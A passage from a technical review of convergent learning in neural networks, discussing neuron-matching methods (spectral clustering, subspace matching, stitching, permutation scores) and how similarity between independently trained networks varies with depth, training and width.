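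Their supplement describes a less greedy method, spectral clustering, which uses the correlations directly and includes those within each network. It builds a graph in which each channel is a point and two channels are linked if their correlation exceeds a threshold (0.2 in the conv2 example). From the correlation table W and the diagonal matrix D of its row sums, it computes the Laplacian L = D − W. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues place strongly linked channels near one another, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then divides the channels into groups, initially 40 in conv1 and 100 in each of the other layers.

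Some of the groups are easy to recognise. In conv1, one group contains channels from both networks that respond to edges at 135 degrees. In conv2, one group has four channels from Net1 and three from Net2 that respond to green objects, and another has three from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. The green group fits the earlier suggestion that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. Other groups contain channels from only one network.

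However, correlated neurons may not be interchangeable. Four green detectors in one network and three in another will fall into one cluster even if one network distinguishes shades that the other does not. Clustering algorithms also return clusters for any data, and Li and colleagues did not compare their clusters with those from rotated or untrained networks. Showing that two groups carry the same information requires testing whether each group's activity can be predicted from the other's.

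### A definition of a matching group

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) built such a test in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They represent a group of neurons by its span, the set of all weighted sums of the group's activation vectors, because the next layer works only with weighted sums of neurons (plus a constant). If two groups have the same span, they can make the same contributions to the next layer.

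Real groups never agree exactly, so the definition has a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Let X be a group of neurons in one network and Y a group in the other. They form an ε-approximate match if

- for every x in X, the distance from x's activation vector to the span of Y is at most ε times the vector's length, and
- for every y in Y, the distance from y's activation vector to the span of X is at most ε times the vector's length.

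If two pairs of groups match, their union also matches, because adding neurons to a group can only enlarge its span. There is therefore a single largest match, called the maximum match, that contains all the others. The maximum matching similarity is the share of the two layers' neurons that belong to this match.

A large maximum match could consist of a hundred one-to-one pairs or of one inseparable block of a hundred neurons on each side. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not the union of smaller matches, and they prove that every match is a union of simple matches. Simple matches can overlap. Suppose x₁ and y₁ both have the activation vector (1, 0), so they match, while x₂ has (0, 1) and y₂ has (1, 1). The set {x₁, x₂] also matches {y₁, y₂}, since each spans the plane. But x₂ and y₂ do not match on their own, so the four-neuron match is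 simple even though it contains a smaller one.

Wang and colleagues find the maximum match by pruning. For an example with two layers of four neurons and ε = 0.5, let f₁ to f₅ be uncorrelated features with zero mean and equal variance.

| Network A | Network B |
|---|---|
| a₁ = f₁ | b₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| a₂ = f₂ | b₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2 |
| a₃ = f₃ | b₃ = (f₃ + f₄)/√2 |
| a₄ = f₄ | b₄ = f₅ |

1. Start with all eight neurons and check each A neuron against the span of B. Sums of b₁ and b₂ reproduce a₁ and a₂ exactly. The best approximation to a₃ uses b₃ and misses by 0.71 of a₃'s length, so the algorithm removes a₃, and a₄ for the same reason.
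2. Check each B neuron against what remains of A. Both b₁ and b₂ pass. The algorithm removes b₄, which has nothing in common with A, and also b₃. At the start, b₃ was an exact sum of a₃ and a₄, but those two are gone.
3. Repeat until a full pass removes nothing. Here that happens on the next pass, which leaves {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}.

The maximum matching similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. The match left after pruning is simple because no single pair within it is close enough to match by itself. Pruning never removes a neuron in the maximum match, because the partners that neuron needs always remain too.

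Unlike Li and colleagues' mapping layer, this test removes b₃. Two neurons in network A predict b₃ perfectly, so a sparse map from A to B would succeed. But network B contains only the sum of f₃ and f₄, and you can't recover either one from it, so the groups don't match.

To find a small match around a neuron v, Wang and colleagues start with the maximum match and try deleting the other neurons one at a time. After each deletion they prune again, and they keep the result if it still contains v. They end with a match around v that can't shrink further. Two layers of n neurons can have exponentially many such matches, so finding them all can take exponentially long. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues instead ran the deletion procedure several times per neuron with some randomness and pooled the results. This could undercount small matches. If a neuron has an excellent single partner but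 a larger group could replace that partner, a run that deletes the partner early will end with the larger group.

### Near-zero matches in deep classifiers

Wang and colleagues applied the method to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and to a VGG network trained on ImageNet. They trained five copies of each network from different seeds and averaged the results over all pairs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.10% for the smallest VGG to 95.33% for the 34-layer ResNet.

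In most convolutional layers the maximum matching similarity was very low, and in the deeper networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and often near the output, but even there Wang and colleagues found very few small simple matches. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons had learned the same thing in two networks. They illustrated the exceptions with two small simple matches from fully connected layers, showing the images that most strongly activated each neuron.

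The result for layers near the input makes sense for these architectures. A first-layer VGG filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, so before the nonlinearity all 64 filters lie in a space of at most 27 dimensions. Two networks can easily span the same small space with different filters, in which case their whole layers would match even though small groups of neurons within them would not.

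Li and colleagues found near-perfect pairs in the first three layers of AlexNet and groups of a few channels in the first two. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the result above comes from the two thresholds being on different scales. The distance from a vector to a span, divided by the vector's length, is the sine of the angle between them. For a single pair of neurons, a tolerance of ε therefore requires a cosine of at least √(1 − ε²) in magnitude. For a group, it requires the other group to reproduce at least 1 − ε² of each neuron's squared length.

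| ε | Lowest cosine for a single pair | Share of squared length a group must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 75% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 25% |

If the activation vectors are centred on their means, the cosine is the correlation. A tolerance of ε = 0.5 then requires a correlation of at least 0.87, whereas Li and colleagues counted a match from 0.5 upwards. Wang and colleagues would have needed ε = 0.87 to accept the same pairs.

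The vectors were not centred, which slightly lowers the correlation needed for a match. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated neurons have a positive cosine. If two neurons' means equal their standard deviations, their cosine is (1 + r)/2, where r is their correlation, and ε = 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.73. For neurons that are rarely active, the mean is small relative to the standard deviation, and the required correlation stays near 0.87. Both values are well above 0.5.

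The same conversion applies to groups. By the estimates above, the mapping layer explained about 66% of the variance in an average conv1 channel when it used all 96 channels of the other network, and about 26% in conv2. Both are below the 75% that ε = 0.5 requires, so the average channel in these AlexNets would probably have failed Wang and colleagues' test even when matched against the whole opposite layer. The best-matched conv1 channels, with correlations near 1, would have passed. That leaves some disagreement about the first layer, where Wang and colleagues found hardly any small matches. Differences in filter size and the possible undercount may explain it, but nobody has run both methods on the same networks.

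A hard threshold can also hide much partial similarity. Suppose half of every neuron's squared length lies in a space that the two layers share, and the other half is unrelated to anything in the other network. Every neuron is then at a relative distance of 0.71 from the other layer's span. At ε = 0.5, the first pass removes every neuron in network A, and those in network B are then removed too. The maximum matching similarity is therefore 0, even though the layers share half their variance.

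Referees raised related doubts in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). One asked how to interpret a similarity that appears only at ε = 0.5. The same referee pointed out that two networks could share a particular combination of all their neurons without any subset of neurons having the same span, and that the method might miss this. The referee also asked for a baseline, such as comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

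In the paper's supplement, trained and untrained networks differed greatly, but two untrained networks were somewhat similar. Wang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the random weights being drawn from the same distribution. The uncentred vectors may also contribute, since a positive average shared by all the neurons makes any two spans look closer. Either way, a moderate maximum match isn't proof of shared learning. The near-zero values in trained networks are harder to dismiss, because the same method could find similarity in untrained ones.

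### Can equal outputs hide unequal layers?

Johnson (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. Networks can often compute the same overall function through different intermediate stages. A lack of matches in a hidden layer is therefore unsurprising, and it may not mean that the networks differ in any important way.

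The example that Johnson gives does not work, however. It has two networks with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. The hidden neurons are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) in one network, and ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) in the other. In both networks, each output is the first hidden neuron minus the second. Johnson states that on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both networks output only zeros, while their hidden layers have no match. Direct calculation gives something else:

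| Input | Hidden layer, network 1 | Output, network 1 | Hidden layer, network 2 | Output, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The networks' outputs differ, but their hidden layers partly match. Each neuron's activation vector is its column in the table, with one entry per input. Both neurons in network 1 have the vector (1, 0), as does the first neuron in network 2. These three neurons match exactly, so the maximum matching similarity is 0.75.

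Johnson also argues that unmatched layers may still be isomorphic as vector spaces and that researchers should then treat them as identical. But any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, so any two layers whose activations span the same number of dimensions would count as identical, whatever they had learned. Even a neuron that detects dogs and a neuron that detects indoor scenes would count as identical, because each spans a line.

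Two networks can compute the same outputs from hidden neurons that don't match. In a simple example, the input x is either 1 or −1. One network has the hidden neuron h = ReLU(x) and outputs h. The other has h = ReLU(−x) and outputs 1 − h. Both output 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, but their hidden activation vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are at right angles, so no tolerance below 1 makes them match. Similarly, when x ranges from −1 to 1, the next layer can recover x exactly from either h = ReLU(x + 1), as h − 1, or h = ReLU(1 − x), as 1 − h. For evenly spread inputs, the cosine between these two neurons' activation vectors is only about 0.5.

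The definition fails here because it omits a constant term. Wang and colleagues justify using spans on the grounds that the next layer computes a weighted sum plus a bias, but a span contains only the weighted sums. Including the constant vector (1, 1) in each span makes the neurons match exactly, because (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0). Centring the activation vectors has the same effect, because the two neurons' vectors then become negatives of each other, with a correlation of −1.

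This flaw probably doesn't explain the near-zero results. The definition leaves out a constant term, but in a layer with hundreds of ReLU neurons, some weighted sum of their activations is likely to come close to a constant. The flaw could matter more for small groups, which have no neurons to spare for approximating a constant.

Csiszárik and colleagues give better support to Johnson's wider point that two networks can have equivalent information despite a low score. They fed one network's layer into the later layers of another through a single linear map plus a constant, a technique called stitching. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a map trained on the classification task itself kept nearly all of the receiving network's accuracy at most depths, and at least 80% of it at the worst depth. Wang and colleagues found almost no matching groups in networks of the same family trained on the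 same data. The later layers can evidently use the other network's information, at least when each neuron may draw on every neuron in the other network's layer.

### How sparse can a working map be?

Csiszárik and colleagues also measured how many of those connections the map needs. Using a ten-layer image classifier, they added an L1 penalty of increasing strength, set every weight below 0.0001 to zero and recorded the stitched network's accuracy. They trained the maps in two ways. Direct matching reproduces the other network's activations, as Li and colleagues' mapping layer does, while task-loss matching adjusts the map until the stitched network gives the right final outputs. (In this classifier they compared channels just before ReLU, not after it.)

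With direct matching, accuracy dropped sharply once about 80 to 90% of the weights were zero. The classifier's layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels, so that leaves roughly 6 to 13 partners per channel in the widest layers and 2 or 3 in the narrowest. A one-to-one map would have 98% zeros in a layer of 64 channels and 94% in a layer of 16, so accuracy dropped before each channel was down to a single partner. The penalty may have caused part of the drop, because it also shrinks the weights it keeps, making the signals to later layers too small.

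Task-loss matching tolerated more sparsity, which suggests that a few partners can carry the information that later layers use, even if they do not reproduce the channel's full activity. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two layers is typically not combinatorial, meaning that pairing neurons or small sets of neurons does not capture it. In the wider layers, their results fit groups of around ten better than groups of two or three. They do not show that these groups are closed, because each channel's ten partners might overlap with its neighbours' partners in a chain running through the whole layer.

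Recent work on many-to-many matching has mostly moved from neurons to other units. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns maps between whole layers of different language models. It finds that each target layer is a weighted combination of several source layers, most of them at a similar relative depth. The maps don't show how the neurons inside those layers correspond.

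The closest recent parallel to Li and colleagues' shared spaces comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed and 16,384 latents. They represented each latent by the direction it writes into the model's activations, and counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

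These unstable latents clustered in a part of the activation space that was similar from seed to seed, and a classifier trained to recognise them in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. They placed 80 features in general positions and confined 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe the plane about equally well, and which set an autoencoder learns depends on the seed. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes this as an approximate freedom to change axes within a group of latents that are active together, in addition to the exact freedom to reorder and rescale them.

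This is only an analogy for neurons, because all 96 autoencoders analysed the same network. The ambiguity therefore comes from the analysis, not from differences between independently trained models. The shared region in GPT-2 is also too large to count as a small group, unlike the plane in the artificial data. The unstable latents effectively fill about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space, which would be more than 450 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Even a random region of that size would contain about 60% of an average direction's squared length.

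Language models may also mix features across groups of far more than four neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on a signal at any token, which made the neurons unusually specialised and easy to interpret. When they trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. The dense MLP was not independent of the sparse one, which it had to imitate and compress, so the figure can't be applied to two networks trained from different seeds. But if two ordinary networks each mixed their features on that scale, and mixed them differently, a search for groups of four would find very little.

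## Which layers correspond most?

In a 2015 study of independently trained copies of AlexNet, the share of neurons with a match fell from 83% in the first layer to 8% in the fourth. Later studies of image classifiers also found the closest correspondence near the input. The evidence from language models is harder to compare, partly because those studies measured something different.

Which layers correspond most can depend on whether we measure how many neurons have a match, how well the neurons match on average, or how long matched neurons stay matched during training. Even the first two measures can rank layers differently. Suppose that in layer P, 30 of 100 neurons have a partner with a match score of 0.9 and the other 70 have one with a score of 0.1, while in layer Q every neuron has a partner with a score of 0.45. Layer P has more matches above 0.5 (30 versus none), but layer Q has the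 higher average score (0.45 versus 0.34).

### A decline with depth in image classifiers

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained two copies of each of four classifiers from different seeds, once on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and once on ImageNet. In each convolutional layer, they recorded one value per channel and image, from the centre of the channel's grid. A randomly chosen position gave nearly the same results. They then found the best map from one copy's layer to the other's, allowing first only a reordering of the channels, then any rotation, then any linear map. The score is the average correlation between the mapped activations and the other copy's actual activations.

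All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth on both sets of photographs. Rotations scored almost as well as unrestricted linear maps, and permutations scored lower. A ResNet50 trained without labels showed the same decline.

Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one copy's layer and repeated the matching to see how much of the permutation score depends on the neuron axes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across each network's layers. The last column gives the smallest and largest amounts by which a layer's original score exceeded its rotated score, as a percentage of the rotated score.

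| Network | Trained on | Permutation score | After rotation | Gain over rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.247–0.752 | 0.215–0.689 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.254–0.828 | 0.242–0.828 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.277–0.769 | 0.239–0.661 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.758 | 0.231–0.684 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10% to 202% |
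| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42% to 90% |

The percentages in the last column must be relative to the rotated score. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as drops, but a positive score can't drop by 202%. Their statement that deep layers still align above 0.5 can only apply to the rotation and linear scores, since every network has a layer with a permutation score below 0.3.

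The rotated scores change how to interpret the early layers' scores. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, one layer scores 0.828 after a random rotation. Rotation never raised a score by more than about 3% in this network, so that layer must have scored at least 0.80 before rotation, making it one of the best-matched layers. Random mixtures of its channels match about as well as the channels themselves, so its high score is not evidence that single neurons correspond.

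A similar calculation works for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The layer with the highest rotated score (0.739) scored at most 0.791 in its own axes, so those axes add at most 0.05. In another layer they add at least 0.26, a 181% gain on a rotated score of at least 0.143. For ResNet18, the corresponding gains are at most 0.14 and at least 0.31. The layers with the highest rotated scores are probably near the input, where all the scores are high. If so, the part of the match that is specific to individual neurons peaks deeper in these two networks, even though the raw score declines from the start.

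In vision transformers, permutation scores also fell with depth, but a random rotation left them about the same in every layer. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the reason is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that transformers use. However, GPT-2 also uses GELU and has neurons that clearly beat a rotated baseline. The choice of activations may matter more. Kapoor and colleagues used each layer's vector for the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. If that vector came from the residual stream, as is usual, there was no reason to expect preferred axes. The MLP neurons of the same transformers might still match.

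### Early in training, and on altered images

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the rotation score over the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Nearly all of the eventual alignment was present after one epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Alignment in the earliest layers hardly changed even in that first epoch, and in some cases it fell slightly. An untrained first layer computes something close to a linear function of the pixels, so a rotation can align two such layers without any learning.

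They conclude that shared input statistics and architecture, rather than the solution to the task, drive the alignment. This contradicts the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard task has few possible solutions, so networks trained on it must agree. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) defends the principle, arguing for strong alignment among minimal solutions to hard tasks.

The timing alone doesn't settle the dispute, because a network can learn a good deal about its task in one epoch of ImageNet, which is about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish when within the epoch the alignment arises. Their ResNet50 trained without labels is better evidence, because its alignment also came mostly in the first epoch. Labels are evidently not necessary for alignment, although a network trained without them is still learning a task.

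These training curves show rotation scores, and single neurons may behave differently. Training usually lowered the permutation correlation in Brown and colleagues' networks, but it raised Kapoor and colleagues' rotation score in later layers. Both results are possible if training makes the overall geometry of two layers more alike but distributes it differently across their neurons.

In their last experiment, Kapoor and colleagues showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, low-contrast photographs and photographs with added noise. Early layers agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, as measured by the rotation score, while later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers was also higher on the sets the networks classified more accurately. This link was minimal in the first layers and grew with depth.

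### Shared features, or the same pixels and labels?

Similarity may be high near the input because all networks need the same basic features, such as edges and patches of colour. Wang and colleagues, who often found higher similarity at both ends of a network, attribute it instead to external constraints. At the input, both networks receive the same pixels, and small filters limit a whole layer to only a few dimensions. At the output, both networks give mostly correct labels, so the layers just before it have to agree enough to produce them.

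Low dimensionality can produce good matches by chance. The first-layer VGG filters from the previous section have 27 weights each. If two networks each had 64 such filters pointing in random directions, and all 27 dimensions carried equal variance, a typical filter's best match would have a correlation of about 0.43 before the nonlinearity. But neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of the variance in a small patch lies in far fewer dimensions. With five dimensions of equal variance, the best chance match would have a correlation of about 0.88. We would therefore expect rotated scores as high as 0.83 from such layers.

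But chance doesn't explain all of the correspondence. In VGG19 on ImageNet, every layer, including the best-matched ones, scored at least 42% higher in its own axes than after rotation. In AlexNet, the first layer has only 96 filters, and each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The near-perfect pairs there therefore can't be due to filters having few weights. Shared pixels probably inflate the scores of early layers, by an amount that differs between networks, and some individual filters probably also recur across networks.

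The argument about labels is less conclusive. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so two networks with identical outputs need to share only ten weighted sums of their last hidden layers. If those layers have 512 neurons each, they could differ in everything else. Training on the same labels necessarily produces a large match only if most of each neuron's activity depends on the image's class, which may well be true near the end of an accurate classifier.

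Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Similarity did not rise near the output in their VGG network on ImageNet, which was less accurate, or when they compared a trained network with an untrained one. Small matches were also scarce near the output, as one would expect if the labels fix only what the layer computes as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues' results with altered images fit too, because the labels no longer keep two networks' late layers similar when the networks no longer classify correctly.

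### Depth in language models

The clearest finding about depth in GPT-2 is that a neuron's most correlated counterpart in another model tends to be at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues counted how many neurons in each layer of one model had their most correlated counterpart in each layer of another, averaging over the four other models. They found this pattern in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, and suggest that studies of larger models could save computation by comparing only neighbouring layers.

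This depth specialisation shows that weak matches aren't scattered at random through the network, and that neurons have different functions at different depths. It doesn't show how good the matches are, because every neuron has a most correlated counterpart, even if the correlation is only 0.1.

Many of the universal neurons have recognisable jobs, and these follow a rough order:

- Neurons that respond to one particular token are mostly in the first two layers, and those that track position in the text are in the first three.
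- Neurons that respond to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium's 24.
- After the halfway point, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as years, become more and more common. At the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities largely take over.

The late pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 medium. Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and negation were instead spread throughout the network. Universality also varies within the early layers. Most of the neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens are in the first quarter of the network, and their excess correlation is small.

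When models differ in design, layers at similar depths also tend to correspond most, but not always. Kapoor and colleagues found that layers at similar relative depths matched best between ResNets and VGGs, using either rotation or soft matching. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* reports that corresponding layers in two language models are often at different relative depths, especially around the middle when one model has more layers than the other. The correspondence was less clear in pairs that included Google's Gemma.

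*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also measured how persistent universality is during training, by computing the share of neurons universal at one checkpoint that were still universal at a later one. This step needs no matching because a neuron keeps its place in the layer during a single training run. The share was more than 80% overall but varied with depth. It was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two of GPT-2 small, lowest in layers 2 to 5, and somewhat higher in the layers before those.

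This persistence is far above chance, since only about 5% of all neurons were universal at any checkpoint. But the universal share also grew between the first two checkpoints, so if 80% to 100% of the neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint remained so at the second, roughly 15% to 32% of the universal neurons at the second must have been newly universal.

High persistence in the last layers doesn't mean that those layers have the most matches or the closest ones. The paper states that universal neurons increase notably in deeper layers, but the table it cites isn't broken down by layer. Persistence also depends on the threshold. A neuron whose excess drops by 0.05 stops being universal if it started at 0.52, but not if it started at 0.70. The middle layers might look volatile only because more of their universal neurons are just above 0.5. A neuron also counts as persistent even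 if its partner has changed, or if it has taken on a new role that the other copy also has.

Even so, it makes sense that neurons near the input and output of a language model would correspond more closely across independently trained copies. All copies read and predict the same tokens, which gives these neurons a fixed reference that neurons in the middle layers lack.

### What happens when two networks share their first blocks

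If middle and late layers differ because their inputs already differ, giving two networks the same early layers should make their later layers correspond more closely. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a network, copying its first few blocks (groups of layers) into a second network, and freezing the copied blocks so that further training could not change them. They then trained the rest of the second network from new random weights.

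Copying two blocks was enough to significantly raise the permutation correlation in the later, freshly trained layers. This held for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Brown and colleagues also stitched pairs of networks together without a connecting map or any reordering of neurons, and the combined network made fewer errors when the two shared frozen blocks. They recommend sharing frozen blocks as a low-effort way to give separately trained networks the same axes, for researchers who want to interpret the networks or combine their parts.

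A rough calculation shows how an early difference can grow. Suppose each neuron feeding into a layer has a correlation of 0.80 with its counterpart in another network and is independent of all other neurons, and both networks use the same weights from that layer on. The weighted sums also correlate at 0.80, but if they follow a bell curve centred on zero, ReLU lowers the correlation to 0.75. It falls to about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.55 after the next three layers. Real networks also learn different weights from their different inputs, which should speed up the decline, but training towards the same labels may counteract it.

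In ConvNeXt and vision transformers, skip connections form a residual stream that still contains the frozen blocks' output at later layers. If half the stream's variance at a later layer came from the frozen blocks and the other half from unrelated additions, its entries would correlate at 0.5 across networks even if the new layers had learned nothing in common. Brown and colleagues do not specify whether they compared the residual stream or neurons inside the blocks, so some of the increase may be carried over from the frozen blocks rather than relearned.

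They tested one version of this idea by removing the nonlinearity after each skip connection in a ResNet-20, which makes the residual stream purely a sum of block outputs. The results were much the same as in the normal ResNet-20, so a linear residual stream doesn't explain why the axes converge. But both versions had skip connections. A network without any, such as AlexNet or VGG, would be the informative comparison, because its later layers can correspond only by learning the same thing again.

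The experiment still weakens the case, often made from poor matches in deep layers, that deep features are arbitrary. The poor matches may instead reflect differences that began in the first layers, in which case two networks with the same first layers could agree at much deeper layers.

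## Do wider and larger networks correspond more?

Wider networks are easier to merge, but there is little sign that their neurons match better. When researchers widened an image classifier by up to 32 times, the average match between two independently trained copies barely changed. Larger language and vision models share more neurons than smaller ones, but the shared neurons are a smaller fraction of the total. Both results are surprising because theory suggests that sufficiently wide networks should be almost identical once their neurons are reordered.

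### Why infinite width should help

Wider layers start out more alike because their starting weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Two layers of ten neurons can differ considerably, but two layers of ten million will contain almost the same kinds of neuron in almost the same proportions. At infinite width, as Brown and colleagues note, the only randomness left in the starting weights is their order. If training then changes similar neurons in similar ways, the trained networks should also be the same except for the order of their neurons.

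*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions. Each neuron affects the others only through that average, so in a very wide network the neurons develop almost independently and remain roughly independent draws from one distribution after training. If the networks are wide enough and the training steps small enough, there is almost certainly a reordering of one network's neurons that makes averaging the two networks' weights nearly equivalent to averaging their outputs.

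For layers with independent random weights, the same paper proves that the squared mismatch under the best reordering cannot shrink faster than m^(−2/n), where m is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs to each. Halving that limit takes 2^(n/2) times as many neurons, which is about a thousand times as many for 20 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as many for 100. The number grows this quickly because each neuron's weights are a point in n-dimensional space, and spacing points a tenth of a unit apart takes about 10 points along a unit line, 100 across a unit square and 10ⁿ in n dimensions.

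Depth makes this worse, because widening one layer gives the neurons in the next layer more inputs. The proof for deeper networks addresses this by grouping neurons that behave almost alike and counting groups instead of neurons. The width it requires still grows exponentially from each layer to the next, which the paper acknowledges is excessive compared with real networks. Training may help by concentrating the weights in fewer dimensions. In experiments on networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, merging worked better when the weights varied in fewer effective dimensions, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate.

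The limit also depends on how the weights and learning rates change with width. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains why trained networks of different widths should approach each other under μP, a scaling rule that adjusts the weights and learning rates to the width, but not under the standard rule. Adding neurons to a network that follows the standard rule may therefore not bring it closer to the limit the argument describes.

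### Loss barriers shrink with width

Most of the experimental support for the argument comes from loss barriers. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and loss L, the barrier is

B = max over α from 0 to 1 of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)].

It measures how much worse a blend of the two sets of weights performs than the networks themselves. The result depends heavily on the order of the neurons. The two-neuron network from the beginning has h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(4 − x) and output 3h₁ + 5h₂. If we average its weights with those of its swapped copy, both neurons become ReLU(0.5x + 1.5), each with an outgoing weight of 4. At x = 4 the averaged network outputs 28, while both originals output 21. If we undo the swap before averaging, the average is identical to the original.

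In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable reordering of neurons leaves almost no barrier between sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, matching neurons by their weights. A barrier remained at normal width, but it shrank as the networks widened and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%, and they suggested that wider networks would do better.

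*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) found the same trend using the correlation matching of Li and colleagues. The study varied the width of ten-layer fully connected networks from 32 to 2,048 neurons per layer, and of ResNet20 from 1 to 16 times its normal width, on four image datasets. The barrier fell as width increased in every case. On ImageNet, the halfway blend of two ResNet50s classified 56.5% of images correctly, 20.1 percentage points below the originals. Doubling the width raised accuracy to 64.2% and cut the barrier to 12.9 points.

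The trend with width may extend beyond pairs of networks. A reordering that aligns network B with A does not necessarily align B with C, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the earlier evidence supports only pairwise alignment. It found that barriers among three networks also decrease with width.

However, the barrier can be low even when neurons match only loosely. Jordan and colleagues report that aligned neurons typically correlate at only about 0.4. Blending the networks averages these imperfectly correlated signals, which cancels some of their variation. If two neurons have equal variance and correlation r, their average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance, or 70% of it when r is 0.4. The loss builds up from layer to layer until the last layers hardly respond to the input. Jordan and colleagues therefore rescaled each neuron in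 the blend to restore its usual mean and spread. The ImageNet figures above include this correction, and without it the blends scored below 1%.

The type of normalisation, which keeps activations in a standard range, matters too. For ResNet20 at eight times normal width, the uncorrected blend scored 90.3% with layer normalisation, which rescales activations while the network runs, but only 32.3% with batch normalisation, which uses statistics stored during training. After the correction, the scores were 93.2% and 94.4% respectively. Rescaling does not change the correspondence between the original networks, so better matching cannot explain the gain of more than 60 points with batch normalisation, and a barrier can evidently fall for reasons unrelated to how well neurons match.

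### A ResNet widened 32 times

Brown and colleagues tested whether wider networks merge more easily because their neurons match better. Using the same setup as Jordan and colleagues, they trained pairs of ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, at widths up to 32 times normal. At each width they measured the barrier after reordering and the permutation correlation averaged over all layers. If better matching explains the easier merging, the correlation should rise as the barrier falls.

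As the last block grew from 64 channels to 2,048, the barrier fell but the correlation stayed nearly constant. The infinite-width argument predicts that the correlation approaches 1. If it does, most of the increase must happen at larger widths.

Two further experiments suggest that width makes averaging networks less harmful even when their neurons are not matched. First, Brown and colleagues blended the two networks without reordering their neurons, and the barrier still fell significantly with width. Jordan and colleagues had not seen this, apparently because they had not recalculated the batch-normalisation statistics for blends made without reordering. Second, Brown and colleagues averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The random network had learned nothing that the trained one could share, yet the damage to accuracy also shrank as the networks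 widened.

Brown and colleagues conclude that wide networks tolerate noise better, and that each network in a blend can act partly as noise to the other. A rough calculation shows how width could help. Suppose a layer of n neurons has trained weights that act mainly along k directions, and we add random weights with the same sum of squares. For an input along one of the k directions, the trained weights produce a response √(n/k) times as large as the random weights do. With k = 16, the ratio is 2 for 64 neurons and about 11 for 2,048. If training uses roughly the same number of directions at every width, added noise does less harm in a wider layer.

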